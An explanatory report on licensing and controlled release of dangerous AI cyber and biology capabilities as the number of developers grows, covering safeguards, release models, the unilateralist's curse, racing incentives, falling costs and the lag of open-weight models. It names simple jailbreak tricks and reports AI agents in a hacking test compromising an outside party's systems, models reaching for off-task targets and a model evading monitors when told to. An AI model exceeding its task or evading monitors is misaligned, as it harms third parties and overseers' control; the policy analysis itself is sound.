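# Licensing and controlled release of dangerous AI capabilities as the number of developers grows

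## What licensing and controlled release mean for AI

Licensing and controlled release are ways to keep dangerous AI capabilities from people who would misuse them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI found that its unreleased model Astra could discover unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems and turn them into working attacks without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that it would give the advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers and later to defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. Two days after the announcement, it released the model to the general public with the stronger safeguards described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

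OpenAI could sort its users this way because the model ran on computers the company controlled. A developer that publishes its model as a file can no longer sort its users, because of how models are made.

### How a model is made and delivered

A model of this kind is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a number for its strength, and these numbers are called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer feeds the network an immense number of examples, largely from the internet, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence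 by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. It is a rough gauge of how capable the model may be. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early and influential case for licensing, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested that regulators might start with models above a very high threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP. That is a hundred trillion trillion operations, probably more than any developer had used at the time. They also warned that better data and algorithms can produce the same ability with less compute, so the relationship between compute and capability changes over time.

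Fine-tuning follows pre-training and is a shorter round of training on chosen examples or with rewards for good answers. It changes the same weights at far lower cost. Developers use it to make a model good at particular jobs and to teach it to refuse harmful requests. Anyone else who has the weights can use it to teach the model to comply with those requests.

Most companies deliver their strongest models through API access: the user sends a request over the internet, and the weights stay on the computers of the developer or a cloud company. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API without giving them the weights. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. This lets researchers with little money study and adapt a model they could never have trained, and lets a hospital or a firm run it without sending private data to anyone. But running a model costs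 far less than training one, so the people able to misuse a published model far outnumber those able to build it.

Safeguards are measures developers use to try to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some are in the model's weights, where fine-tuning has given it a tendency to refuse. Developers also put filters around the model to block certain requests and answers, and they monitor each user's whole account for abuse. A jailbreak is a way to get past these safeguards. Bengio and colleagues give examples that need little skill, such as putting the request in Morse code, asking in a language that is rare in the training data, or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions in separate conversations. Many leading models now resist most of these tricks, but attackers keep finding others.

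On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a high refusal rate is a weaker barrier than it sounds, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusal, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once nearly six times in ten. This calculation is only an illustration, since real attempts are not independent and filters and account monitoring back up the refusals. The *International AI Safety Report* update (Bengio, 2025) reported that sophisticated attackers could get past the safeguards on earlier models about half the time when they had ten attempts. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that tighter safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, some of them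 unrelated to security.

Filters and monitoring work only when users access the model through the developer. Once a person has downloaded the weights, they can run the model without either, and a small team can cheaply fine-tune away the refusals that remain. The developer also cannot take the file back. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove it, which deters casual users, but copies survive on private disks and other people can post them again. A developer that later discovers a dangerous ability can issue a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Weights can spread even when the developer restricts who receives them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted the weights on several websites.

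### What makes a capability dangerous

A dangerous capability is a model's ability to give serious help to someone trying to cause mass harm, chiefly through cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Help counts as serious relative to what the same person could do without the model. Companies write this comparison into their safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, collects such policies from twelve developers. Under OpenAI's policy, a model meets the "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It meets the "Critical" threshold if an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if the model, connected to laboratory equipment, could do the whole job without people.

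Evidence that a model can carry out cyberattacks can be quite direct, and a working attack on real software is about the strongest evidence available. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if, with no human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI feared that the training data contained answers from the test. It built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, and while taking it also found and used two unreported flaws that were not in the test. In trials led by human experts, it also built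 an attack that took over the host computer when a browser opened a single file.

The danger is harder to judge in biology. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, but growing a pathogen takes more than good advice about a protocol. Testing directly whether a model helps someone grow one would be illegal and unethical, so researchers use harmless stand-in tasks. Early studies of this kind found that models gave little or no benefit over an internet search, while a later one found that models without safeguards helped substantially. Some experts maintain that equipment, regulated materials and practical skill remain serious obstacles for a novice. Several companies tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models were dangerous, though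 they had not shown that they were.

Cyber and biology models also differ in a way that matters for control. A cyber model can produce the weapon itself, since an exploit is code, while someone using a biology model's advice or design must still obtain materials and do laboratory work.

In both cybersecurity and biology, the abilities that help attackers are also useful to other people. Defenders need to find flaws before they can repair them, which is why Anthropic gave organisations that maintain critical software early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, under Project Glasswing. Vaccine developers use knowledge of viruses. A blunt restriction therefore hinders useful work even when it stops attackers.

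### Where a control can act

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe a chain that runs from the development of a capability through its diffusion to its use, then to an initial harm and the wider damage that follows. Governments and companies can step in at several places along it:

- Buying chips. Pre-training a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable of its time, takes so many specialised chips that they may form a chokepoint, an input that an activity needs and that few suppliers can provide. A government can restrict who buys them.
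- Training. An authority can demand notice or require permission before a large training run. A developer can also leave dangerous material, such as data on pathogens, out of the examples.
- Keeping the weights secure. A thief who copies the weights has everything that a published file would have given him. Eleven of the twelve company policies that METR compared include measures against theft. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft up to December 2025, though they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.
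- Releasing. The developer can keep a model in-house, offer it through an API, publish the weights, or use staged release, in which successively wider groups get the model and the developer decides again at each step.
- Using. With API access, a company can filter requests and close accounts. It can also require vetted access, under which only users whose identity and purpose it has checked may use the riskier functions.
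- Obtaining whatever else the harm requires. Firms that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who is buying. A cyberattacker needs less: a computer within reach that has a usable flaw, or a stolen password. Prompt repairs and a second login check do the corresponding work there.

Rules on training and release work only if every developer that can build a dangerous capability cooperates or can be compelled to. A DNA supplier's check depends on the supplier instead, and it works the same way whichever AI model the customer consulted, if any.

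### Kinds of licence

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. OpenAI's thresholds for Astra come instead from its Preparedness Framework, which the company wrote and can rewrite. METR compared twelve such policies and found that nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development, but a company that breaks its own policy does not break the law for that reason alone.

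A licence to train applies before the model exists. Anderljung and colleagues compare it to the special certificate that an experimental aircraft needs in the United States before any flight, even a test. They reason that a thief may steal a model, or staff may use it inside the company, long before launch. The authority cannot yet know what the model will be able to do, so it has to judge the developer's security and procedures. A licence to release applies to a finished model, much as a drug maker must show test results before it may sell a medicine. The authority can then examine the model itself, but it has no say over anything that happened earlier.

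An export licence governs what crosses a border, whether chips, weights or technical knowledge, and the authority decides largely by destination and recipient. A licence to use governs who may use something. The US Federal Select Agent Program comes close to this for certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Most people who possess, use or transfer them must register, pass a security assessment and admit inspectors. Vetted access to an AI model is similar, except that a company does the checking and sets the rules. Licensing can also be de facto, when no statute requires developers to submit releases for government approval but they cannot in practice refuse.

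### Misuse and loss of control

The harms described so far begin with a person who wants to cause them, but a model can also do damage that nobody asked for. Earlier in 2026, AI agents taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym compromised an outside party's systems, in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened the isolation of its training computers. It then built a test with tempting targets placed around a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI also reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

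The extreme form of this problem is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require a model with sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them against its overseers, and an opportunity to do so. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. The Hugging Face incident fell far short of loss of control, since OpenAI could still halt its training and change the set-up.

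A control may help with one of these dangers and do little about the other. Checking customers' identities is a sensible defence against criminals, but it doesn't help with a model that misbehaves in the developer's own laboratory before there are any customers. A licence to release the model also comes too late to prevent that. Rules on training and limits on what a model can access while it runs apply to both dangers. So does securing the weights, which must prevent theft and may one day have to stop a model from copying itself elsewhere. DNA screening works whether a person or a model places the order.

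When Anderljung and colleagues proposed licences in 2023, they had in mind models that cost tens of millions of dollars in computing and that few companies could make. The cost of matching any given model has kept falling, and Bernardi and colleagues expect that restricting a fixed level of ability would eventually mean restricting ever smaller organisations, perhaps even individuals. Some of those organisations will work under governments that require no safeguards. Which of these controls still work when many organisations in several countries can build a capable model?

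## What each additional developer does to a restriction

A restriction on a dangerous capability fails if a single developer lets the capability out. The developer might publish the weights of a model that has it, sell access without checking the customers, or lose the weights to a thief. Suppose that N developers have such a model, and that each lets it out within a given period with probability p. If what one developer does has no bearing on what the others do, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one does not is

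1 − (1 − p)^N

| Number of developers | p = 0.5% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 10% | 18% | 64% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% | 99% |

If p is 5% for each developer, the chance of at least one release is 23% with five developers and 64% with twenty. To hold that chance at 10%, p would have to fall to about 0.5% with twenty developers and about 0.1% with a hundred. In general, keeping the same total chance with ten times as many developers requires p to be about a tenth as large.

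The same reasoning applies to delay. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats each way of getting a capability as a channel that opens at a random time, with a constant average rate. The rates of independent channels add up. If one developer lets a capability out at a rate of 0.05 per year, the average wait is 20 years, but with twenty such developers acting independently it is one year.

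### Shared evidence, shared rules and imitation

The formula assumes that developers are identical and independent, but real developers are neither. If they decide independently but have different values of p, the total is higher than if they all had the average value. For example, twenty developers with an average p of 5% might all be fairly careful, or nineteen might never release anything while the last one certainly will. The risk depends heavily on the least careful developers, so a survey showing that developers are careful on average would be weak evidence that the risk is low.

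Links between developers' decisions can raise or lower the overall chance of a release. If all developers always made the same choice, the chance would stay at 5% regardless of their number. If no two of the twenty ever released in the same circumstances, their separate 5% chances would add up to 100%.

Developers who share evidence are more likely to make the same choice. Suppose that half the time the test results are alarming and nobody releases, and half the time they are reassuring and each developer releases with probability 10%. The average p is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of twenty developers releases falls from 64% to 44%. However, if all twenty rely on the same test and it misses a danger, a second or third developer's review offers no protection.

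Shared rules can lower p for many developers together. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* suggests that the United States and China, whose laboratories produce the vast majority of top models, could agree on common safety guidelines for releasing them. How many developers the rules cover matters as much as how strict the rules are. If a rule reduced p to zero for eighteen of twenty developers but left the other two at 5% each, the total would still be almost 10%. Those two might also become less careful, because they would attract customers the others turn away. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that such customers would likely turn to hosts in adversary nations or providers with more permissive policies. It also suggests that even hostile governments might agree on narrower limits, such as refusing service to terrorists.

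Copying a release puts more versions of the capability into circulation but cannot affect whether the first release happens. Expecting a release can make the first one more likely, because a developer that thinks a rival will publish within months sees little harm in publishing first, which raises its own p. Restraint may spread in the same way. Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release Mythos publicly. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites that decision as a sign that the dangers are no longer hypothetical. OpenAI held back Astra's advanced cyber functions in September, but two cases are too few to show that one company followed the other.

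### The unilateralist's curse

Even a careful, well-meaning developer may release a restricted capability. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers agents who all want what is best for everyone and differ only in their judgement. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, and each kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive*, who believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, pieced the mechanism together and published it. They judged that the benefit outweighed the help it would give to countries seeking the bomb, and their decision was enough to make the mechanism public even though all four governments had chosen secrecy.

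In the mathematical version, an action has a true value V to the world, which nobody knows. Each agent estimates V with a random error of its own and acts if the estimate is positive. When V is negative, an agent acts wrongly if its error exceeds −V. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the probability of this is p = 1 − F(−V), and the chance that at least one of N agents acts is again 1 − (1 − p)^N. The errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic, but they don't cancel out, because the action happens whenever the most optimistic agent's estimate is positive.

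Bostrom and colleagues consider a case where the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the true value is −1. Each agent then has a 16% chance of acting wrongly. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is already about 50%, and the formula gives 97% for twenty. These figures depend on how harmful the action is relative to the typical error. If the true value were −3, the chance that any of twenty agents would act is less than 3%. The curse therefore applies mainly to releases that are harmful on balance but arguably useful, and it is stronger where the evidence is poor. It is therefore probably a larger problem in biology than in cybersecurity, where tests give more direct evidence.

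Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which an agent in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. They describe several ways to do this. The simplest is for the agents to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. This is risky for AI developers, since a detailed account of what a model can do may help an attacker. The agents also may not know who else could act, and people who have seen the same facts often still disagree.

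An agent can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by asking what the action would be worth if its own estimate were the highest in the group. Its decision only makes a difference in that case. Careful bidders at auctions make a similar correction, because the winner is usually the person who overestimated the value most. If the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, for example, two agents should each act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four agents only if it exceeds 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, stresses that agents who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the curse, so it is not a law about groups as such. This is correct in theory, but in practice each developer would need to know roughly how many others there are and how wrong they tend to be, and would have to put benefits and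 deaths on one numerical scale. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this.

In the remaining approach, agents keep their own opinions but let the group decide. They can follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or act only if they believe a majority would approve. A vote works well in the model because the outcome depends on the median estimate instead of the highest one. In a precedent from biology, a large group of American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, in 1974 and kept to the suspension until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. But relying on national law recreates the problem between countries, since the most permissive country then decides for the world. It is also unclear who should vote. A vote among the developers leaves out everyone else whom a release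 would affect, and a developer that intends to ignore the result could still take part.

Creating an international rule involves the reverse of the curse. If a treaty needs every signatory's ratification, any one government can block it, so the government most pessimistic about the treaty decides the outcome. Adding parties makes a harmful release more likely and a unanimous agreement to prevent it less likely.

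A serious objection to this deference is that much progress has come from people who ignored the majority. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers would presumably have voted against leaking them, and many people are now glad that he leaked them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another reply from the same forum, defends unilateral action in general. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have been a useful corrective in societies with strong pressure to conform. AI developers are under little such pressure, because their customers and investors reward them for releasing.

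### How competition changes p

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects a developer's caution. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

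Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins. Each team has a 1/n chance of winning, so the expected loss is ε/n. Gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ and e both equal to 1, the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. It rises because each team is less likely to win when there are more teams, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter and it has less reason to be careful.

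The risk depends on enmity as well as the number of teams. If e falls to 0.5 in the same example, two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears, but with five teams the risk is still 60%.

Adding teams can make the race less dangerous when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Only weak teams then risk low safety, and in a large field the winner is seldom weak. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, so that skill counts for much more than risk-taking, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. With µ = 1, the same change raises it from 56% to 72%. If every team knows every other's capability, the leader needs to take only enough risk to stay ahead of the second team. Extra teams narrow that lead, so they always add risk. AI developers are probably closer to this last case, because they publish benchmark scores and can try one another's products.

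The race has a single prize and the disaster comes from the winner's own AI, so its percentages are not estimates of p. But a similar incentive applies here, because a developer that spends months on safeguards, or refuses doubtful customers, may lose business to one that doesn't. If an increase from five developers to twenty also raised p from 2% to 5%, the chance of at least one release would go from 10% to 64%, compared with 33% if p stayed at 2%. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a newer economic model of firms racing to develop AI, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, and also warns that competition can favour speed over safety.

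CNAS expects governments and large firms to be more risk-averse than consumers and to demand safer products. This demand gives a developer a commercial reason for good safeguards, but it does little to restrain one that gives its weights away and has no paying customers to lose.

### Falling costs and the burden of enforcement

The number of developers changes as AI becomes cheaper. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, sets out an economic framework that starts from an individual actor, such as a company, a government or a criminal group. The actor has a reason to acquire a capability when its value to them exceeds the cost of building it or getting it another way.

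Once someone has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall because hardware improves, algorithms need less computing and knowledge spreads. More actors then find the capability worth the price. The authorities will tolerate only a certain amount of access, so enforcement has to hold back a growing number of actors. Eventually this may take more money, staff or political support than the authorities can sustain, and the control then weakens even though the policy hasn't changed.

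As an invented example, suppose that five actors find a capability worth its cost today, and that the number doubles every year as the cost halves. The authorities can tolerate twenty actors having it and can hold back fifty more. For the first two years, they don't need to hold anyone back. After three years, forty actors want the capability, and the authorities hold back twenty of them. After four years, eighty want it, and the control fails because the authorities would have to hold back sixty but can only hold back fifty. An export control that doubled the cost for everyone would postpone this failure by a year. Doubling the authorities' capacity would also postpone it by a year, and each further year would require another doubling.

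Sytsma therefore treats export controls and rules on access to cloud computing as ways to buy time. They deter only actors for whom the capability is barely worth its price. A government that values it at a hundred times the cost will pay more. The restrictions buy more time if enforcement costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises, as they might where one automated check can cover many users.

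In Sytsma's framework, a control fails only when three conditions hold at once, so falling costs alone are not enough. Policy can influence two of the three conditions. The framework gives no date for failure, which would depend on how quickly costs fall and how many actors want the capability. It does give a reason to use the time before failure to control access to other things an attacker needs, such as synthetic DNA, which may stay scarce after capable models become common.

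### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Whether a restriction has to deal with a growing number of developers depends on what it targets. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A policy with a frontier target concerns only the most capable and expensive models at any given time. One with a fixed-capability target tries to restrict a specific level of ability, such as helping a novice attack an electricity grid, for as long as that ability is dangerous.

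The cost of training the best model has kept rising, so the group that can afford it may stay small, while the cost of matching any particular model falls. Regulators can keep a rule about the frontier limited to the few developers who have moved ahead by dropping last year's models from its scope. They can't narrow a rule about a fixed capability this way, because a model that could help someone make a pathogen last year can still do so when a hundred organisations have its equal. Only the fixed-capability rule therefore has to cover a growing number of developers.

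Toner was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which models its approach to terrorism on controls over weapons of mass destruction. It proposes that states track advanced chips and stop smuggling, that the weights of the most advanced models be protected from theft, and that companies build safeguards against malicious use. Toner accepts that each measure may have a place but thinks permanent denial is the wrong goal. To explain why, she imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more intrusive while achieving less.

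The same tool can work for one target and fail for the other. Toner observes that export controls on chips cannot prevent someone from putting eight processors in a basement, but might well limit who can assemble the hundreds of thousands needed for a frontier model. A fixed compute threshold, such as the 10^26 FLOP that Anderljung and colleagues suggested, applies only to the frontier at first. As hardware gets cheaper, more developers will cross the threshold, while better algorithms will let others stay below it.

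Some people reply that the frontier is what matters even for misuse, because defenders with the best models can protect everyone against attackers with older ones. Toner thinks this will work to some extent and in some cases. A better model can find a flaw sooner, but a hospital still has to install the repair. She favours delaying the spread of a dangerous capability for a limited time, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to allow time to build defences. She excludes loss of control from her argument because societies have experience of adapting to the misuse of new tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

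### What more developers add to defence

The calculations so far count each developer only as a possible leak, but additional developers may also help defenders. With more developers, more people can search software for flaws, including flaws in programs and languages that a large American company might overlook. Commey builds this into a model with three groups: sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals; opportunistic attackers with few resources; and a scattered population of defenders. When a developer withholds an AI model, the sophisticated adversaries look for a substitute. They may steal weights, use a foreign model, or train their own on the restricted model's outputs, while many defenders can do none of these things.

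In Commey's baseline, adversaries find a substitute after 1.05 years on average and defenders after 1.43. A year into the restriction, about 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have the capability. Publishing the model at the start would have given all of them the capability, a gain of 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders. Withholding the model gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage if, and only if, they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

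This does not show that publishing is better. Opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get access, so publication takes them from nearly nothing to full access. Nobody can recall the weights afterwards, and defenders who have the AI model may still be slow to act on what it finds. Commey's analysis also uses assumed rates and treats the groups' searches as independent, which excludes events such as one large leak that supplies everyone at once. Controlled access, early access for defenders, and publication with or without safeguards each came out best under some of the assumptions Commey tried. Withholding may achieve a great deal if the main threat is a large number of amateurs, but little if it is a capable state.

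A growing number of developers also weakens the case for any one of them to show restraint. If twenty developers each have a p of 5%, perfect restraint by one lowers the total only from 64% to 62%, but its customers, including defenders, lose access immediately. All twenty can reason this way, and if they all act on it, no restriction remains. A common rule avoids this problem if it covers nearly all developers.

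Keeping the number of developers small also has drawbacks. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* cautions that even a few large providers may have too many users and requests to check properly. CNAS warns that a decentralised market makes it harder to control access and coordinate on safety, but also that a monopoly could erode a government's power if the provider became too big to fail. If hospitals, banks and the armed forces all ran on one company's models, a government could hardly suspend that company's licence, even after a dangerous release.

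## How fast costs fall and how many can build capable models

The cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of roughly three or four a year. Better algorithms and data reduce the training compute needed for a given result, and chip makers sell more computing power per dollar. Both trends are hard to measure because a "level of ability" has to mean a score on some test.

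### What the same ability costs each year

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its May 2026 data, which include estimates of training compute for some models, allow a rough check on how fast algorithms improve. OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train the first GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 and scores 126. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3, which was released 21 months later and scores 133. DeepSeek at least matched GPT-4's ability with less than a sixth of the compute, an improvement of about 2.8-fold a year.

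A broader estimate agrees with the result from that one pair of models, which could mislead on its own. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a trend to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The 95% range was five to fourteen months, or a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold fall each year.

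Hardware improves more slowly. Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos (2023), in *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware*, found that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every 2.1 years for chips used in machine learning, or 1.4-fold a year. Multiplying the two central rates gives a fall in cost of about 3.9-fold a year, and the range for algorithms widens this to between 2.5-fold and 7.3-fold. A capability that costs $100 million to reach today would then cost:

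| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | $40 million | $16 million | $2.6 million |
| 3-fold | $33 million | $11 million | $1.2 million |
| 3.9-fold | $26 million | $6.6 million | $430,000 |
| 7.3-fold | $14 million | $1.9 million | $35,000 |

The four-year figures differ by a factor of more than seventy, so no single figure is a sound basis for planning. Even at the slowest rate, a small company could afford the capability in four years. The table covers only the final training run. Developers also pay for staff, data and failed experiments, although later developers can skip some of those experiments by reading what the first ones published.

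*Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes licensing frontier models the way the United States certifies aircraft, projected that a model at the threshold for regulation, which then cost over $150 million, would cost $1 million by 2028. This implies that costs fall about 3.5-fold a year, a rate that so far looks about right or slightly cautious. Salvador, the paper's author, put the cost of GPT-4 at around $100 million. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of V3, which would be a fall of about fivefold a year from GPT-4, but that sum leaves out the company's earlier experiments. Salvador thought licensing could work partly because few developers could afford a dangerous model. On Salvador's projection, that reason will no longer hold within a few years for any fixed level of danger.

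### Why the largest investors stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of greater compute efficiency. The access effect lets more actors afford a given level of performance. The performance effect lets every actor get better performance from the same budget, so the largest investors reach new levels first.

Suppose one developer spends $1 billion on a model, another spends $10 million, and costs fall threefold a year. In a little over two years, the smaller developer will be able to afford a capability that costs $100 million today. By then, the larger developer's $1 billion will buy what would cost about $10 billion today. A few rich companies will therefore usually be the first to develop a dangerous new capability, and their tests can give everyone else some warning. Pilz and colleagues conclude that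 these companies' testing and release decisions matter most, and that governments should prepare for the same capability to become widely available later.

Followers catch up much sooner than efficiency gains alone would allow, which shortens the warning. If the only help were a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would trail by about four years. Moonshot, a Beijing company, released the weights of Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5 came out in August 2025. According to Epoch AI, Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the ECI and took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. GPT-5 scores 150 and took perhaps eleven times as much, though Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative. At the average rate of algorithmic progress, an elevenfold saving should take more than two years. Followers have advantages that the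 trend leaves out, such as knowing which approach worked and being able to train on a leading model's outputs, which is called distillation. They may also do better on benchmarks than in real work.

### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models trail closed ones by about half a year in most of the recent measurements. The newest comes from *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests frontier models. Moonshot's open-weight K3.1 Pro equalled Anthropic's closed Mythos 5 on three simulated cyberattacks. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, four and five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June.

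In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cyber version of Epoch AI's index to estimate that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was as capable at cyber tasks as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier.

AISI had made a broader comparison in July, giving each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks. The easiest tasks were suited to a technical person with little security training, and the hardest to an expert with ten years' experience. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar results and compared their release dates. On these tasks and on simulated attacks, open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

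The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, found that how far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the skill. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on cyber tasks, but overall it was closer to GPT-5.2, which was six months older than GLM-5.2.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the leading closed models in general ability by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. This test was lenient, because an open model counted as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. When Epoch AI instead required the best estimate of the open model's ability to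 be strictly higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months.

It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI found that the lag in cyber ability was shrinking, while Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general ability rose slightly from its 2023 to October 2025 average of three months. A change of one or two months is no larger than the effect of choosing a different statistical test.

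The difference in ability between open and closed models can also change while the lag stays the same. AISI estimates the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. At the faster rate, a six-month lag means that the best closed models can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as open models can. At the slower rate, the tasks are about 1.7 times as long.

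Someone who has a model's weights may still be unable to run it at home. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) fills about 500 gigabytes even when compressed, and the largest consumer graphics cards hold around 32. However, as of August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, smaller models that fit on a consumer card matched frontier performance within a year or less. That finding predates the large gains in cyber ability of 2026, so it may not hold for them. An attacker can also rent a server. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack would cost, at list prices, about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

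### Cyber ability from April to December 2026

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small company with about 20 computers and weak defences. The 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second. By mid-May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six out of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three out of ten attempts.

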